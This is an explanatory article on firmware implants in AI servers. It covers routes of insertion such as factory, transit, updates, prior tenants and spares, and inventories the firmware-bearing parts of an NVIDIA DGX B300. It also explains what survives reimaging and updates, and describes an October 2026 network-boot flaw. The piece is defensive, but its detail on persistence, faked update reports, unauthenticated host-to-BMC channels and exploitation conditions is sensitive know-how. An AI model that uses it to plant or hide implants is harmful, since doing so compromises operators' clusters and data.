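# Firmware implants in AI servers: where they could persist and how to check for them

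## What a firmware implant is and how one gets into a server

A firmware implant is malicious code in the software of one of a server's smaller components, such as a network card, a drive or the chip that administers the machine. An administrator can wipe an infected server, reinstall its operating system and put it back to work still compromised. From 2020, attackers used an implant in Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers to erase the disks, and the implant remained after the owners reinstalled the operating system, so it could erase them again. Eclypsium, which sells firmware-security tools, explains in *The iLOBleed Implant* that the code was in the administering chip, which reinstalling an operating system doesn't touch.

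The problem is most serious for anyone building an isolated cluster, a group of servers with no network connection to the outside, because any implant already in the machines will still be there after the cluster is sealed off.

### What reimaging misses

Administrators usually clean a server by reimaging it, which means wiping its drives and installing a fresh copy of the operating system. That deals with the drives, but a server also contains many other small computers. Andrew Regenscheid of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that a system may contain "tens or hundreds of microcontrollers" with their own programmable firmware (Regenscheid 2017, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft that NIST finalized the next year).

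Firmware is software that a device keeps on its own chip and runs on its own processor. It stays in place when the power goes off, and owners may update it rarely or never, according to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). Many components keep it on SPI flash, a small memory chip on the circuit board. The best-known example is UEFI, the firmware that starts the main processors and loads the operating system. UEFI firmware sits on the motherboard, so it survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the drives (Eclypsium, 2020). It also runs before the operating system and with higher privilege, so it can undermine the security software that loads later. It is awkward to inspect because manufacturers solder the chip to the board, as the security writer Bruce Schneier relays in *New UEFI Rootkit*.

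An implant is malicious code or hardware placed in a machine to stay there and act later. Persistence is its ability to survive a particular cleaning step, so the term is meaningful only when the step is named. Code in memory does not survive a reboot. Code on a drive survives a reboot but not reimaging. Code in SPI flash survives both and may also survive a firmware update.

Three protections stand in the way, and each has a gap that matters later.

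Signed firmware carries its maker's digital signature, which the device checks before installing the image. A valid signature shows that the maker released the image, but the image may still have flaws or be out of date. Many devices allow a rollback, which is the installation of an older, correctly signed version with known flaws. The code that checks signatures can also be wrong, including on the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small always-on computer that administers a server independently of its main processors. In 2025 the server maker Supermicro fixed a logic error that let attackers pass off malicious firmware as valid on its BMCs, and the security firm Binarly then found a way around the fix, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025).

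Secure boot extends the signature check to start-up. Each stage checks the signature of the next before running it, so altered code should stop the chain. But the main processors' start-up chain covers only part of a server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports a test in which a team at the chip maker, with full access to a BMC, used it to write to the main system's SPI flash and turn off secure boot by changing the stored settings.

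Network cards, GPUs and drives use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without going through the main processors. A device with malicious firmware can use DMA to read memory unrelated to its job. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which memory each device can reach by DMA, but only after software on the main processors turns it on, and only as strictly as that software configures it. Eclypsium pointed out in 2019 that the BMC is designed to have continual access to the main system's memory and firmware so that it can reinstall the system.

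### Vulnerability, implant, hardware modification

News about firmware security is mostly about vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could use to get in. A server can have a vulnerability without ever having been attacked, so finding one doesn't show that the server has an implant. In October 2026, a vulnerability came to light in TianoCore EDK2, the open-source code on which nearly all major server makers build their UEFI firmware. It lets an attacker run code during start-up, but only on machines with certain network-boot configurations. The attack also has to land within a few moments of the start-up sequence and needs tuning to the specific hardware (Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*). runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) describes flaws that may let an attacker establish persistence. They affect eight makes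 of BMC and firmware, including those of Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

An implant is what an attacker leaves behind after exploiting a weakness, though someone with the right access can install one without exploiting anything. Patching the weakness doesn't by itself remove an implant that is already there. The update may also fail, as it did on Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers where the implant blocked BMC updates and reported that they had succeeded. Firmware that matches the manufacturer's copy bit for bit contains no implant added by an attacker, but it may still have many weaknesses. People overlook this as often as they assume that patching removes an implant.

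A hardware modification is a physical change to the machine, such as an added chip or a substituted component. Rewriting every firmware image in the server does not remove it. In principle, a hardware modification can be seen, while a firmware implant alone does not change how the board looks. The categories can overlap, as when someone swaps a flash chip for another with altered contents. But a vulnerability calls for an update, a firmware implant for a trusted rewrite or a new chip, and altered hardware for inspection and replacement of the board.

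### Five routes into the machine

An attacker's earliest opportunity to insert an implant is at the factory. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, gives the example of malware inserted into the UEFI software on a motherboard's soldered flash chip (MITRE). The attacker needs access to the firmware before the maker writes it to the chip, to the equipment that writes it, or to a supplier further up the chain. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a NIST practice guide, includes front companies that pose as legitimate suppliers among the relevant threats (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022). A server compromised at this stage arrives in unbroken packaging, and if the implant was added before the firmware was signed, the firmware carries a genuine signature. However, a tampered production batch goes to many customers, so the attacker can't easily target one of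 them, and any of them might find the implant.

Intercepting a server in transit lets an attacker choose which customer receives the implant. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a classified newsletter article from the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" in them, repackaged them and put them back into transit. One consignment was bound for the Syrian state telecommunications company. The article doesn't specify whether those implants were firmware or hardware. Interception requires temporary physical custody of the machine, knowledge of its destination and an implant prepared for that model, which in practice points to a state or to someone with help inside a shipping carrier.

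AI servers with NVIDIA chips have also been opened and closed again on their way to customers. US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments they suspected were headed for China, and in one 2024 case people in the supply chain described trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the Dell servers themselves (The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), carrying a Reuters report). Nobody has suggested that those trackers altered any firmware.

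An update package can expose a server to an implant if someone has tampered with it or if it contains a vulnerability. To supply a tampered package, an attacker needs either access to the maker's build system or signing key, or control of the delivery channel and a device that checks signatures badly or not at all. The maker may also publish a vulnerable package in good faith, and once the operator installs it, the attacker needs only a way to reach the device. Rolling firmware back to a vulnerable older version creates the same risk. Eclypsium warns that even the newer Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers, whose BMC firmware relies on a hardware root of trust (the component on which all the other checks depend), are open to implants if they accept such versions. Update packages deserve particular suspicion in a cluster because the same file goes into every machine.

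An earlier owner or tenant needs the least to install an implant. Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers to one customer at a time, and Eclypsium rented one from IBM's SoftLayer service for a test it published in February 2019. The researchers changed one bit of a comment in a text file in the BMC firmware and added an administrator account to the BMC. They gave the server back, rented machines until they received the same one again, and confirmed the match by serial number. IBM's reclaim process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware, the BMC's logs and its old root password.

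Two design errors together allowed this. The internal channels between the main system and the BMC have no authentication, so only the BMC's own signature check could have blocked the image. The provider also did not rewrite the firmware between customers. The attack required an ordinary rental and control of the operating system.

It was one test at one provider, and the researchers chose a data center with a small pool of a Supermicro model they already knew to be vulnerable. IBM rated the issue low in severity, while Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. By the time of publication, IBM appeared to be fixing it. The general problem has remained relevant longer than the specific finding. Mosayyebzadeh (2019) observed that such clouds do check or rewrite firmware between tenants, but that tenants cannot verify the result and must trust the provider. Buyers of second-hand servers have the same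 problem, and they usually know less about who used the servers before.

An operator's own earlier use of a server can also expose its firmware. If the server spent six months on an ordinary network before joining the cluster, anyone who broke into its operating system in that time may have had a chance to alter the firmware. *Malware Buried Deep Down The SPI Flash* (Boutin and Vachon, 2018) describes the first UEFI implant that researchers found in real attacks. A software tool running on the victim's machine read part of the SPI flash, altered it and wrote it back, so no one had to open the case.

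The fifth route is through spare parts. In July 2010 Dell called customers to warn that replacement motherboards for four PowerEdge server models might contain malware. A Dell representative confirmed this to a customer in *PowerEdge R410 replacement motherboard contains malware?!* (peternli, 2010), and at first said the code was in the management firmware. A day later Dell corrected this, saying the malware was a known Windows worm in flash storage on the board, outside the firmware. New servers shipped from the factory were clean. SecurityWeek's *Dell PowerEdge Motherboard Malware Clarification* traced the infection to test software that had been infected through human error, and listed conditions for harm that few customers could have met.

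This accident had little effect, but it is instructive because the boards came through a repair channel with its own stock and test equipment, and went into servers that their owners had accepted long before. A deliberate attacker using this route needs access to the spares depot, the test bench or the technician's van.

### What cutting the connection changes

Isolating a cluster keeps strangers from reaching its machines and stops an implant from contacting its operators over the network. Eclypsium's search found 7,799 Hewlett Packard Enterprise BMCs reachable from the open internet, 44 of them with obvious signs of ransomware on the login page. The NSA's beacon was useful only because it called back, several months after installation, and let its operators survey the network. In an isolated cluster, that call would fail. A hardware modification with its own transmitter, such as a location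 tracker, could still send a signal out.

Anything that got in before the sealing remains, however, and some of it can act without outside instructions. Erasing disks or corrupting data, for example, requires no outgoing message. A compromise can also still spread over the internal network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* singles out BMCs and firmware management as points from which a compromise can cascade across a cluster, and exploiting the network-boot flaw of October 2026 requires only the internal network.

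Two of the five routes stay open for the life of the cluster because someone must keep bringing in updates and spare parts. Operators can reduce this exposure by updating less often, but known vulnerabilities then go unpatched for longer.

Isolating a cluster can also hide signs of an implant. Diamond and colleagues describe an invented scenario in which a company buys servers from a familiar reseller, finds them 25% slower than its old ones, and then notices them sending unexpected traffic to foreign addresses. The traffic prompts an investigation that uncovers counterfeit parts and embedded malware. In an isolated cluster, the same traffic would fail to get out, and nobody would notice unless the operators logged failed attempts. Consistent with this, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists both compartmentalized supply chains and isolated facilities among the measures that could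 be needed to defend against highly capable states.

Three questions matter for each component in the server: who can write its firmware, what erases it, and who would notice a change. In the SoftLayer test, any customer could write the BMC's firmware, nothing in the reclaim process erased it, and only the testers noticed the change. The first question covers everyone who has had the necessary access since the factory first programmed the chip. The third is the hardest to answer well. The firmware version a component reports is weak evidence, because an implant can falsify it. Noticing a change therefore depends on something the implant doesn't control, such as a direct reading of the flash chip or attestation (a signed report of the loaded firmware) that relies on separate hardware.

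## Listing every processor and firmware chip in an AI server

An operator has to know that a component exists before asking who can write its firmware. NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a good example because NVIDIA publishes its specification, its firmware versions and a sample readout from one machine. It has eight GPUs, two Intel Xeon main processors, ten drives and ten high-speed network cards. NVIDIA divides it into two sliding trays, one for the motherboard and one for the GPUs.

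The readout in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has 70 lines. Eight of them are stores of GPU settings, which leaves 62 pieces of running firmware. The readout omits the drives, the on-board Ethernet chip and the TPM (a security chip that holds keys and measurements), although NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, lists firmware versions for all of them. The readout also has only one line for each of the two DPUs, each of which contains four processors. Adding the missing parts, and counting the two main processors separately even though they share one UEFI image, brings the total to 81. Optical modules, which the buyer supplies, can add twelve more.

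Even 81 is an undercount, because it includes each GPU or drive as one processor when each usually contains several. It also leaves out voltage regulators and memory modules, which store small amounts of settings data.

### The components of one server

Several kinds of wiring connect these components. GPUs, network cards and drives use PCIe, a fast connection that also carries DMA. I2C and the closely related SMBus are slow two-wire connections that carry temperature readings, resets and sometimes firmware updates. SPI connects a chip to its flash memory. LPC and its successor eSPI are low-speed connections between the main system and the BMC.

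Standby power is the small amount of power a server draws when it is plugged in but switched off. Any component on standby power can run code while the machine appears to be off.

NVIDIA publishes the numbers of most parts but seldom says which chip holds their firmware. In the table, "usually" or "probably" marks the common arrangement for that type of part or an inference from NVIDIA's instructions.

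| Component | Number | Processor | Where the firmware is | What reaches it | Standby power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processors | 2 | Intel Xeon 6776P, with small security processors inside | Usually UEFI's flash chip | PCIe, eSPI | No |
| UEFI | 1 image | Runs on the main processors | SPI flash on the motherboard | Main processors, BMC | Does not run, but the BMC can usually reach the chip |
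| BMC | 1 | Usually a small Arm chip | Its own flash | eSPI or LPC, PCIe, USB, network | Yes |
| HMC | 1 | Management processor | Flash on the GPU baseboard | The BMC | Probably not |
| External roots of trust | 7 | Microcontrollers | Usually inside the chip | The component each one checks | Yes for the motherboard's two |
| GPUs | 8 | GPU with internal microcontrollers | Usually flash beside each GPU | PCIe, NVLink, HMC | No |
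| NVLink switches | 2 | Embedded controllers | Usually flash on the baseboard | NVLink, management card | No |
| NVLink management card | 1 | Network chip | Usually SPI flash | Probably PCIe | Probably not |
| Baseboard FPGA | 1 | Programmable logic | Usually flash | HMC | Probably not |
| "SMA" entries | 12 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| PCIe switches | 2 | Controller inside a Broadcom chip | Usually SPI flash | PCIe | No |
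| ConnectX-8 NICs | 8 | Embedded processors | Usually SPI flash | PCIe, network, HMC | Probably not |
| On-board Ethernet | 1 | Intel network chip | Usually SPI flash | PCIe, network | Usually |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | 2 cards, 8 processors | Network processor, Arm cores, BMC and root of trust on each | Several chips on each card | PCIe, SMBus, network, management port | BMC has a separate power input |
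| Drives | 10 | Controller with several cores | Usually the drive's own flash | PCIe | No |
| Programmable logic chips | 4 | Logic, with no processor | Usually inside the chip | Usually I2C | Yes |
| Power supplies | 12 | Microcontrollers | Usually inside the microcontrollers | Usually I2C from the BMC | Yes |
| TPM | 1 | Security microcontroller | Inside the chip | Usually SPI | Probably not |
| Fans | None separate | BMC firmware sets their speed | With the BMC's firmware | BMC | Not applicable |
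| Optical modules | Up to 12, extra | Microcontroller | Inside the module | I2C from the network card | Probably not |

The programmable logic chips, or CPLDs, control functions such as the order in which parts of the board receive power. An FPGA is a larger programmable logic chip. NVIDIA doesn't explain the "SMA" label. There is one SMA entry per GPU and four for the ConnectX-8 cards, so they are probably small management controllers, but an operator would have to ask NVIDIA to confirm.

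The standby column is based largely on NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*. An ordinary power cycle starts new firmware on the PCIe switches, UEFI and the GPU tray. New firmware on the roots of trust and CPLDs starts only after someone disconnects all the power supplies from the mains, probably because those chips otherwise never lose power. The BMC has its own reset and runs whenever the server is in standby. If fewer than three power supplies work, the BMC is the only part of the server still available.

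Switching off a B300 stops its GPUs but leaves many other components running, so an operator has to unplug all twelve power cables to stop every processor.

The BlueField-3 cards deserve a closer look, because one line in an inventory hides so much. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) describes a DPU as hardly part of the host server at all, since it has its own processor, memory and storage. NVIDIA lists eight separate permanent stores on a BlueField-3:

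- a 32 MB flash chip for the network firmware
- two small chips, one for the card's identity and one for its power circuitry
- two 64 MB flash chips for the BMC's firmware, and 512 MB for its settings
- 40 GB of flash for the start-up firmware of the Arm processor
- a 128 GB solid-state drive for the card's operating system, logs and applications

The card's BMC is an ASPEED AST2600 with its own root of trust, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField Management*, and it works even when the card's main operating system is down. It runs a complete Linux system, which NVIDIA's *BMC Management* identifies as part of the open-source OpenBMC project. A B300 therefore has two more Linux computers in its DPUs' BMCs, and potentially another two in the DPUs' Arm processors.

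An operator can set the card to behave as an ordinary network card. The Arm operating system then does not start, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, but installing a firmware bundle still starts Linux on the card. The chips and their contents remain, so the card should keep its full entry in the inventory.

Other makers' versions of the same server have different parts. Supermicro's *SYS-822GS-NB3RT* (2026) has eight 800-gigabit network ports, like the B300, but it has six larger power supplies instead of twelve and a separate storage controller for its start-up drives. NVIDIA also sells a B300 that takes power from a rack-wide bar. That version has no power supplies inside, so its count falls to 69, and the power supply firmware is in power shelves elsewhere in the rack.

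### A thousand servers, or racks of 72 GPUs

A cluster of 1,000 such servers has 81,000 components with their own firmware, including 10,000 drives and 12,000 power supplies. A full set of optical modules raises the total to 93,000, not counting the modules in the network switches at the other end of the cables. Each power supply has three firmware images, which NVIDIA labels primary, secondary and community, so the power supplies hold 36,000 images in total.

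The number of different firmware images is far smaller than the number of components. NVIDIA's August 2026 guide lists about two dozen firmware versions for the whole server, and the firmware on the DPUs' extra processors adds to that. If all the servers have identical parts, an operator can check the 81,000 components against a few dozen reference images. A second supplier of drives or power supplies adds images. Buying uniform hardware and keeping it on one firmware release makes checking much easier, but it also gives an attacker fewer models to prepare for.

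NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-scale system that connects 72 GPUs, with 18 compute trays that hold the GPUs and nine switch trays that join them. A DGX B300 has two NVLink switch chips on its GPU baseboard, but in the rack each switch tray is a separate computer. Each has its own BMC, UEFI, roots of trust, three CPLDs and operating system, according to the switch entries in NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases*, which covers the successor model. NVIDIA also lists firmware for the rack's power supplies and for the controller that manages them.

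A rack has more management computers to check than separate servers with the same number of GPUs, even though it arrives as one product. A B300 server has four (a BMC, an HMC and a BMC on each DPU), so nine servers with 72 GPUs between them have 36. In a 72-GPU rack, each compute tray has a BMC and an HMC, and Lenovo's GB300 tray also has one BlueField card, which adds a third. With the nine BMCs in the switch trays, that makes 63, not counting the power shelves. For 8,000 GPUs, the totals are about 7,000 management computers with racks and 4,000 with B300 servers.

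### How the host and the BMC reach each other

The BMC can switch the server on and off, show the server's screen to a remote administrator and present a disk image as if someone had plugged in a drive. These functions require connections between the BMC and the host (the main processors and the operating system on them).

HD Moore, in *Lights Out*, a talk on BMC security from runZero, counts five kinds. Three run from the host to the BMC:

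- A command channel over LPC or eSPI, through which the host can add a BMC account, set its password or load new firmware. It belongs to IPMI, an older standard for managing servers.
- A mailbox that exists only on Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines and grants full administrator rights.
- Bridges inside several ASPEED chips that let the host read and write the BMC's memory. ASPEED ships them enabled, and a server maker's firmware can turn them off.

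The other two connections run from the BMC to the host. The BMC acts as a keyboard or disk over USB, and it may be able to access the server's memory over PCIe using DMA. Moore considers DMA access proven on one older Hewlett Packard Enterprise BMC and a work in progress on ASPEED chips. Neither end authenticates the other on any of the five connections.

The B300's documentation doesn't name the chip its BMC uses, so someone has to inspect the board to find out whether the ASPEED bridges apply. The B300 certainly has the command channel. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* shows how an operating system administrator can change the BMC's network address from the server's command line without a BMC password. Eclypsium's SoftLayer test relied on the same type of channel.

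Many servers also have a small private network between the host and the BMC. *DSP0270 1.3.1*, from the server management standards body DMTF, allows makers to build it over USB or PCIe. On the B300, the BMC has a preset address on this network, and NVIDIA's update tool can work across it. A BMC login protects the network, but this does little good if the command channel can create that login.

The BMC also provides access to the GPU tray. Administrators updating the tray's components through the BMC send every package to the same destination, regardless of which chip it is for. The BMC connects to the DPUs over a slower SMBus link, which NVIDIA's *BlueField Management in NIC Mode* describes using to monitor and reset the card. The host can rewrite a DPU's software over PCIe if the operator has configured the card to trust the host.

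A BMC needs a network connection that works when the host is off. It can have a dedicated port, which the operator can connect to a separate management network, or it can share a port with the server. A BMC that shares a port sends its traffic over a side channel called NC-SI to one of the server's ordinary network chips, which puts it on the same cable as the server's traffic. The network chip recognizes packets for the BMC by their hardware address and virtual network (VLAN) tag.

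Moore points out that when the BMC shares a network port with the server, the switch applies one set of access rules to both, written for the server, not the BMC. In an isolated cluster, other servers on the ordinary network may then be able to reach the BMC, even if the operator believes that management traffic has its own network. The network chip must also stay on in standby, and its firmware handles every packet that the BMC sends or receives, so an implant in that chip would be well placed to interfere with both the server and the BMC.

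The B300 has a dedicated BMC port, so its main BMC doesn't need to share a port. On its BlueField DPUs, however, the card's BMC and Arm processor share one socket, so a single cable connects both to the network. They share it through a three-port switch on the card, which the card's BMC controls, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide*. Lenovo's GB300 tray has separate management sockets for the BMC, the operating system and the BlueField card, and an operator should know which of them are cabled.

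### Getting the inventory out of the machine

Redfish is the broadest of the usual ways to list a server's processors and firmware chips. It is a standard web interface on the BMC that returns the name and version of each piece of firmware the BMC tracks. On the B300, it also lists PCIe devices and storage, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*. The BMC uses PLDM, a lower-level message format, to request firmware versions from devices and send them updates over SMBus or PCIe. Operators rarely use PLDM directly, but many entries in a Redfish list come from it.

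PCIe enumeration is a useful cross-check on Redfish because it doesn't involve the BMC. At start-up the host finds every device on its PCIe connections and gives each an address, and the operating system can then print the list. The list covers the GPUs, network cards, drives and PCIe switches, roughly 30 of the 81 components, and omits power supplies, CPLDs and roots of trust. It normally identifies a device's model but not its firmware version.

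Matching PCIe entries to physical parts also takes some work. NVIDIA's port table for the B300 has 13 network entries for 11 network devices, because each DPU appears twice. The high-speed entries are numbered 0 to 15, but only twelve of those numbers have a port. The other four probably belong to the NVLink management card, which an operator counting sockets would miss because it has none on the outside of the server.

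NVIDIA's own sample readout shows how far to trust a neat list:

- It has two entries labelled as ConnectX-7 cards, although the B300's specification has none. Their version numbers are in the same series as BlueField-3 firmware, so they are almost certainly the DPUs.
- One PCIe switch has version 1.0.8 against 0.0.8 in the update package, and the tool marks it up to date.
- One GPU has the same version as the other seven and the tool marks it out of date, because it found no package version to compare.

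None of this suggests tampering, but a script that checks the "up to date" column across 1,000 servers will raise false alarms and could miss a real mismatch. The 66-entry sample Redfish reply in the B300 manual isn't a safe baseline either. Its versions match those in the DGX H100 edition of NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*, so the sample probably came from that older machine.

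A list can also depend on the server's power state and BMC release. On Dell servers with NVIDIA's H100 baseboard, the BMC leaves the GPU baseboard out of its inventory when the server is off. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* describes this omission as intended behavior that causes updates to fail their inventory check. On the B300, NVIDIA fixed a fault in BMC release 01.02.08 that had made the firmware inventory inaccurate over IPMI. Two lists from the same machine are comparable only if the server was in the same power state and running the same BMC release for both.

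To fill the gaps, the operator has to query each DPU's BMC separately, read drive versions from the operating system and query the network cards for details of their optical modules. The operator then has to check the results against the maker's parts list and the open chassis, because these methods find only components that respond to queries. A chip that someone added to the board without connecting it to a management bus would not appear in any of the lists.

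## What survives when a server is wiped and reinstalled

Reinstalling the operating system on a DGX B300 rewrites the contents of its drives and a few stored settings. Unless the procedure includes a firmware update, all 81 components keep their existing firmware.

### A reinstall, step by step

Operators of large clusters usually reinstall over the network, because a central server can supply the same software to hundreds or thousands of machines. The details differ between tools, but the steps come in much the same order.

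The provisioning software first uses the BMC to restart the server and boot it from the network once. This changes one boot setting and usually adds a line to the BMC's event log.

UEFI then starts the main processors and begins a network boot, which follows a specification called PXE. According to Quarkslab, a French security firm, the firmware obtains a network address and a list of boot servers, downloads a small first program from one of them, checks its signature if secure boot is on, and runs it. This all happens in memory and normally writes nothing permanent. But the code that does it was already on the server before the wipe. It includes the motherboard's UEFI firmware and often a driver from the network card's boot ROM, which is start-up code that the card supplies to UEFI. An implant in either one is already running when the first clean software arrives.

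The first program loads a temporary operating system into memory, and that system wipes the drives. The wipe may only write a new partition table, which takes a second and leaves the old data in place, or it may overwrite every block. Either way, the temporary system can only send requests to the drive's controller, whose firmware translates them into writes to physical memory cells.

Next the installer copies the new image to the drive and puts a boot loader in a small start-up partition. Finally, it adds the boot loader to the boot list in the UEFI settings and sets up accounts, network addresses, drivers and the cluster software. Some operators also reset the BMC password or install firmware updates at this point. Some drivers load firmware into a device's working memory each time the system starts, but that copy disappears when the device loses power.

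### Reboots, power removal, updates and secure erase

A reboot restarts the main processors and UEFI, so code that existed only in the server's main memory is gone. It doesn't restart the BMC, which runs on standby power, so an implant that exists only in the BMC's memory can survive any number of server reboots without being written to flash. An implant that exists only in a DPU's memory may also survive them.

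Fully removing power clears every implant that was only in memory, once the remaining charge has drained, but flash keeps its contents. The B300's roots of trust and programmable logic chips load new firmware only after full power removal, so an altered image that someone wrote months ago could run for the first time when the power returns.

A firmware update replaces one component's code and usually leaves its settings alone. Many devices keep two copies of their firmware so that a failed update doesn't disable them, and an update may write only one copy. Update tools also commonly skip a component that already reports the newest version, so an implant can report that version and the tool will never attempt the update unless the operator forces a rewrite.

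Secure erase is a built-in drive command that makes the controller either erase all user data, including data in spare cells that the operating system can't address, or discard the key that encrypts the data. It doesn't erase the drive's firmware or the areas reserved for the controller. It also affects only the drive that receives the command, so erasing the ten drives in a B300 does not erase the two solid-state drives on its BlueField-3 cards.

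In the table below, "survives" means an implant in that store remains there afterwards. The last column assumes the update works as the maker intended. The entries describe the usual design for each type of part, and operators should confirm them for their exact model.

| Store | Reboot | Full power removal | Reimaging | Secure erase of the server's drives | Update of that component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
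| Ordinary data on the drives | Survives | Survives | Erased if the wipe overwrites it | Erased | Survives |
| UEFI flash | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Replaced, but a backup copy may remain |
| UEFI settings | Survive | Survive | Survive, with a new boot entry | Survive | Usually survive |
| BMC flash | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Replaced, sometimes in only one of two copies |
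| BMC configuration | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the installer resets it | Survives | Depends on the option chosen |
| DPU internal storage | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Replaced in part, since a BlueField-3 has eight stores |
| NIC flash and boot ROM | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Code replaced, settings usually survive |
| GPU flash | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Replaced |
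| HMC flash | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Replaced, but a backup copy may remain |
| SSD firmware and reserved areas | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive | Firmware replaced, other reserved data survives |
| Programmable logic | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Replaced, effective after full power removal |

Apart from the first row, only the last column removes anything much.

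### Cloudborne

In 2019, Eclypsium tested how IBM's SoftLayer cloud service cleaned servers between customers and found a weakness it named Cloudborne. IBM's reclaim process removed the extra account the researchers had created but left their one-bit change to the firmware. Of the places listed in the table, it cleaned part of the BMC configuration and none of the BMC flash. A malicious customer would not have needed to get the machine back, since the aim would be for the next customer to receive it.

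IBM replied publicly in February 2019. It said it would reinstall the factory firmware on every BMC before the server went to another customer, erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords. It said it knew of no client data that the weakness had put at risk, and that it had rated the weakness low severity because of the steps it had taken and the difficulty of an attack.

According to the reply, the rewrite covered even BMCs that already reported up-to-date firmware. This matters because Eclypsium's altered image would presumably have reported the same version as the original, so a procedure that updated only old firmware would have missed it. A forced rewrite would have removed the harmless bit Eclypsium had changed, but it might not have removed a working implant, because of the way most devices carry out updates.

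### When the old firmware installs the new

In an ordinary update, the firmware already running on the device receives the package, checks the signature, writes the new image to flash and reports the new version number after a restart. If the running firmware contains an implant, it can interfere with each of these steps. The implant can discard the package and report success, as iLOBleed did on Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. It can also allow the update and add itself to the new image.

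Checking the manufacturer's signature doesn't help here, because the package is genuine but the code that handles it is compromised. Reading the firmware back through the device is also unreliable, because an implant can return a stored clean copy.

An implant that survives a firmware update is harder to build than one that merely runs. A normal update will remove a crude implant, so updates are still worth installing. But a successful update is weak evidence that the device was clean before or is clean now, and it is weakest against the attackers most capable of getting an implant into an isolated cluster.

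On many servers the BMC can write UEFI's flash chip directly while the main processors are stopped, so an implant in UEFI isn't running and can't interfere with the write. However, a compromised BMC could write an altered image or put one back later.

An external root of trust can do better if it controls access to the flash chip, so that the component can't write its own firmware without the root of trust checking the result. The operator then has to trust one small chip with simple firmware instead of a complete Linux system. Some devices also have a recovery mode in which code permanently fixed in the silicon loads a new image without running the firmware in flash. On other devices, someone has to connect equipment directly to the flash chip. Eclypsium warns that recovering from a compromised BMC can mean rewriting SPI flash chips by hand across many servers.

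For each component, an operator should find out which chip writes the new firmware and whether the old firmware is running during the update. "Update through the BMC" is ambiguous. For UEFI, it may mean that the BMC writes the flash chip. For a network card or GPU, it may mean only that the BMC delivers the package to the old firmware, which then installs it.

The order of cleaning matters for the same reason. If an operator rewrites UEFI first, an implant in the BMC can restore the altered UEFI before the BMC is cleaned. It makes more sense to clean the BMC first, preferably by a method that doesn't run its existing firmware, and then use it to rewrite UEFI.

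### Implants in UEFI

UEFI is the most familiar host for an implant because one there can reinfect a reinstalled system. The UEFI implant that Boutin and Vachon described wrote malware onto the Windows drive when the machine started, so it could infect the drive again after a wipe. An attacker targeting a Linux AI server would need different code, either to handle Linux's file systems or to alter the operating system in memory as it loads.

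A firmware implant that alters the operating system in memory would also work on a server that has no operating system installed. Some clusters boot every node from the network and keep the whole system in memory, so there is nothing on a drive to infect or inspect. Operators sometimes regard this as cleaner than a local installation, and for ordinary malware it is, but an implant in the UEFI flash still runs before the operating system loads.

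News reports also use the term UEFI malware for altered boot loaders, which are programs on the drive's start-up partition that UEFI runs. They start before the operating system and can hide from it, but they are ordinary data on a drive, so overwriting the whole drive removes them. They survive if the installer formats the main partition but keeps the old start-up partition.

Secure boot is supposed to stop altered boot loaders. Its lists of trusted signatures are in the UEFI settings, which reimaging leaves alone, so an attacker's changes to those lists survive a reinstall. The keys may also have been insecure from the start. In the PKfail case, device makers shipped products with test keys never meant to leave the laboratory. Baran (2026), in *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers*, reports more than 200 affected device models. Anyone with the matching private key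 could change what those machines trusted. Another group of flaws, LogoFAIL, was in the code that displays the manufacturer's logo at start-up, where a malformed image could make the firmware run an attacker's code.

### The network-boot flaw of October 2026

The flaw in EDK II is especially important here because it exposes a server during network boot, which is usually the first step of a reinstall.

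While a machine boots from the network, the PXE driver listens for network error messages and copies each one into a fixed-size field without properly checking its length, so an oversized message overwrites the memory beyond the field. This design error is in both the IPv4 and the IPv6 code. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 and assigned it CVE-2026-97631.

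An attacker needs no password, but several things have to be true:

- The server is booting from the network at that moment. According to Red Hat, systems that start from a local disk, and systems already running, are not exposed by this path.
- The attacker can send a message to the server's network address. Baran notes that the sender can be any distance away on the network.
- To run code, the attacker knows the exact build of the target's firmware. Without that knowledge, the attack only crashes the machine and stops it from booting.

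In the worst case, the attacker's code runs with the highest privilege before the operating system loads. Google's engineers demonstrated this in a laboratory. Their code switched off the firmware's signature checks in memory, and the machine then started an unsigned operating system with secure boot still enabled, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

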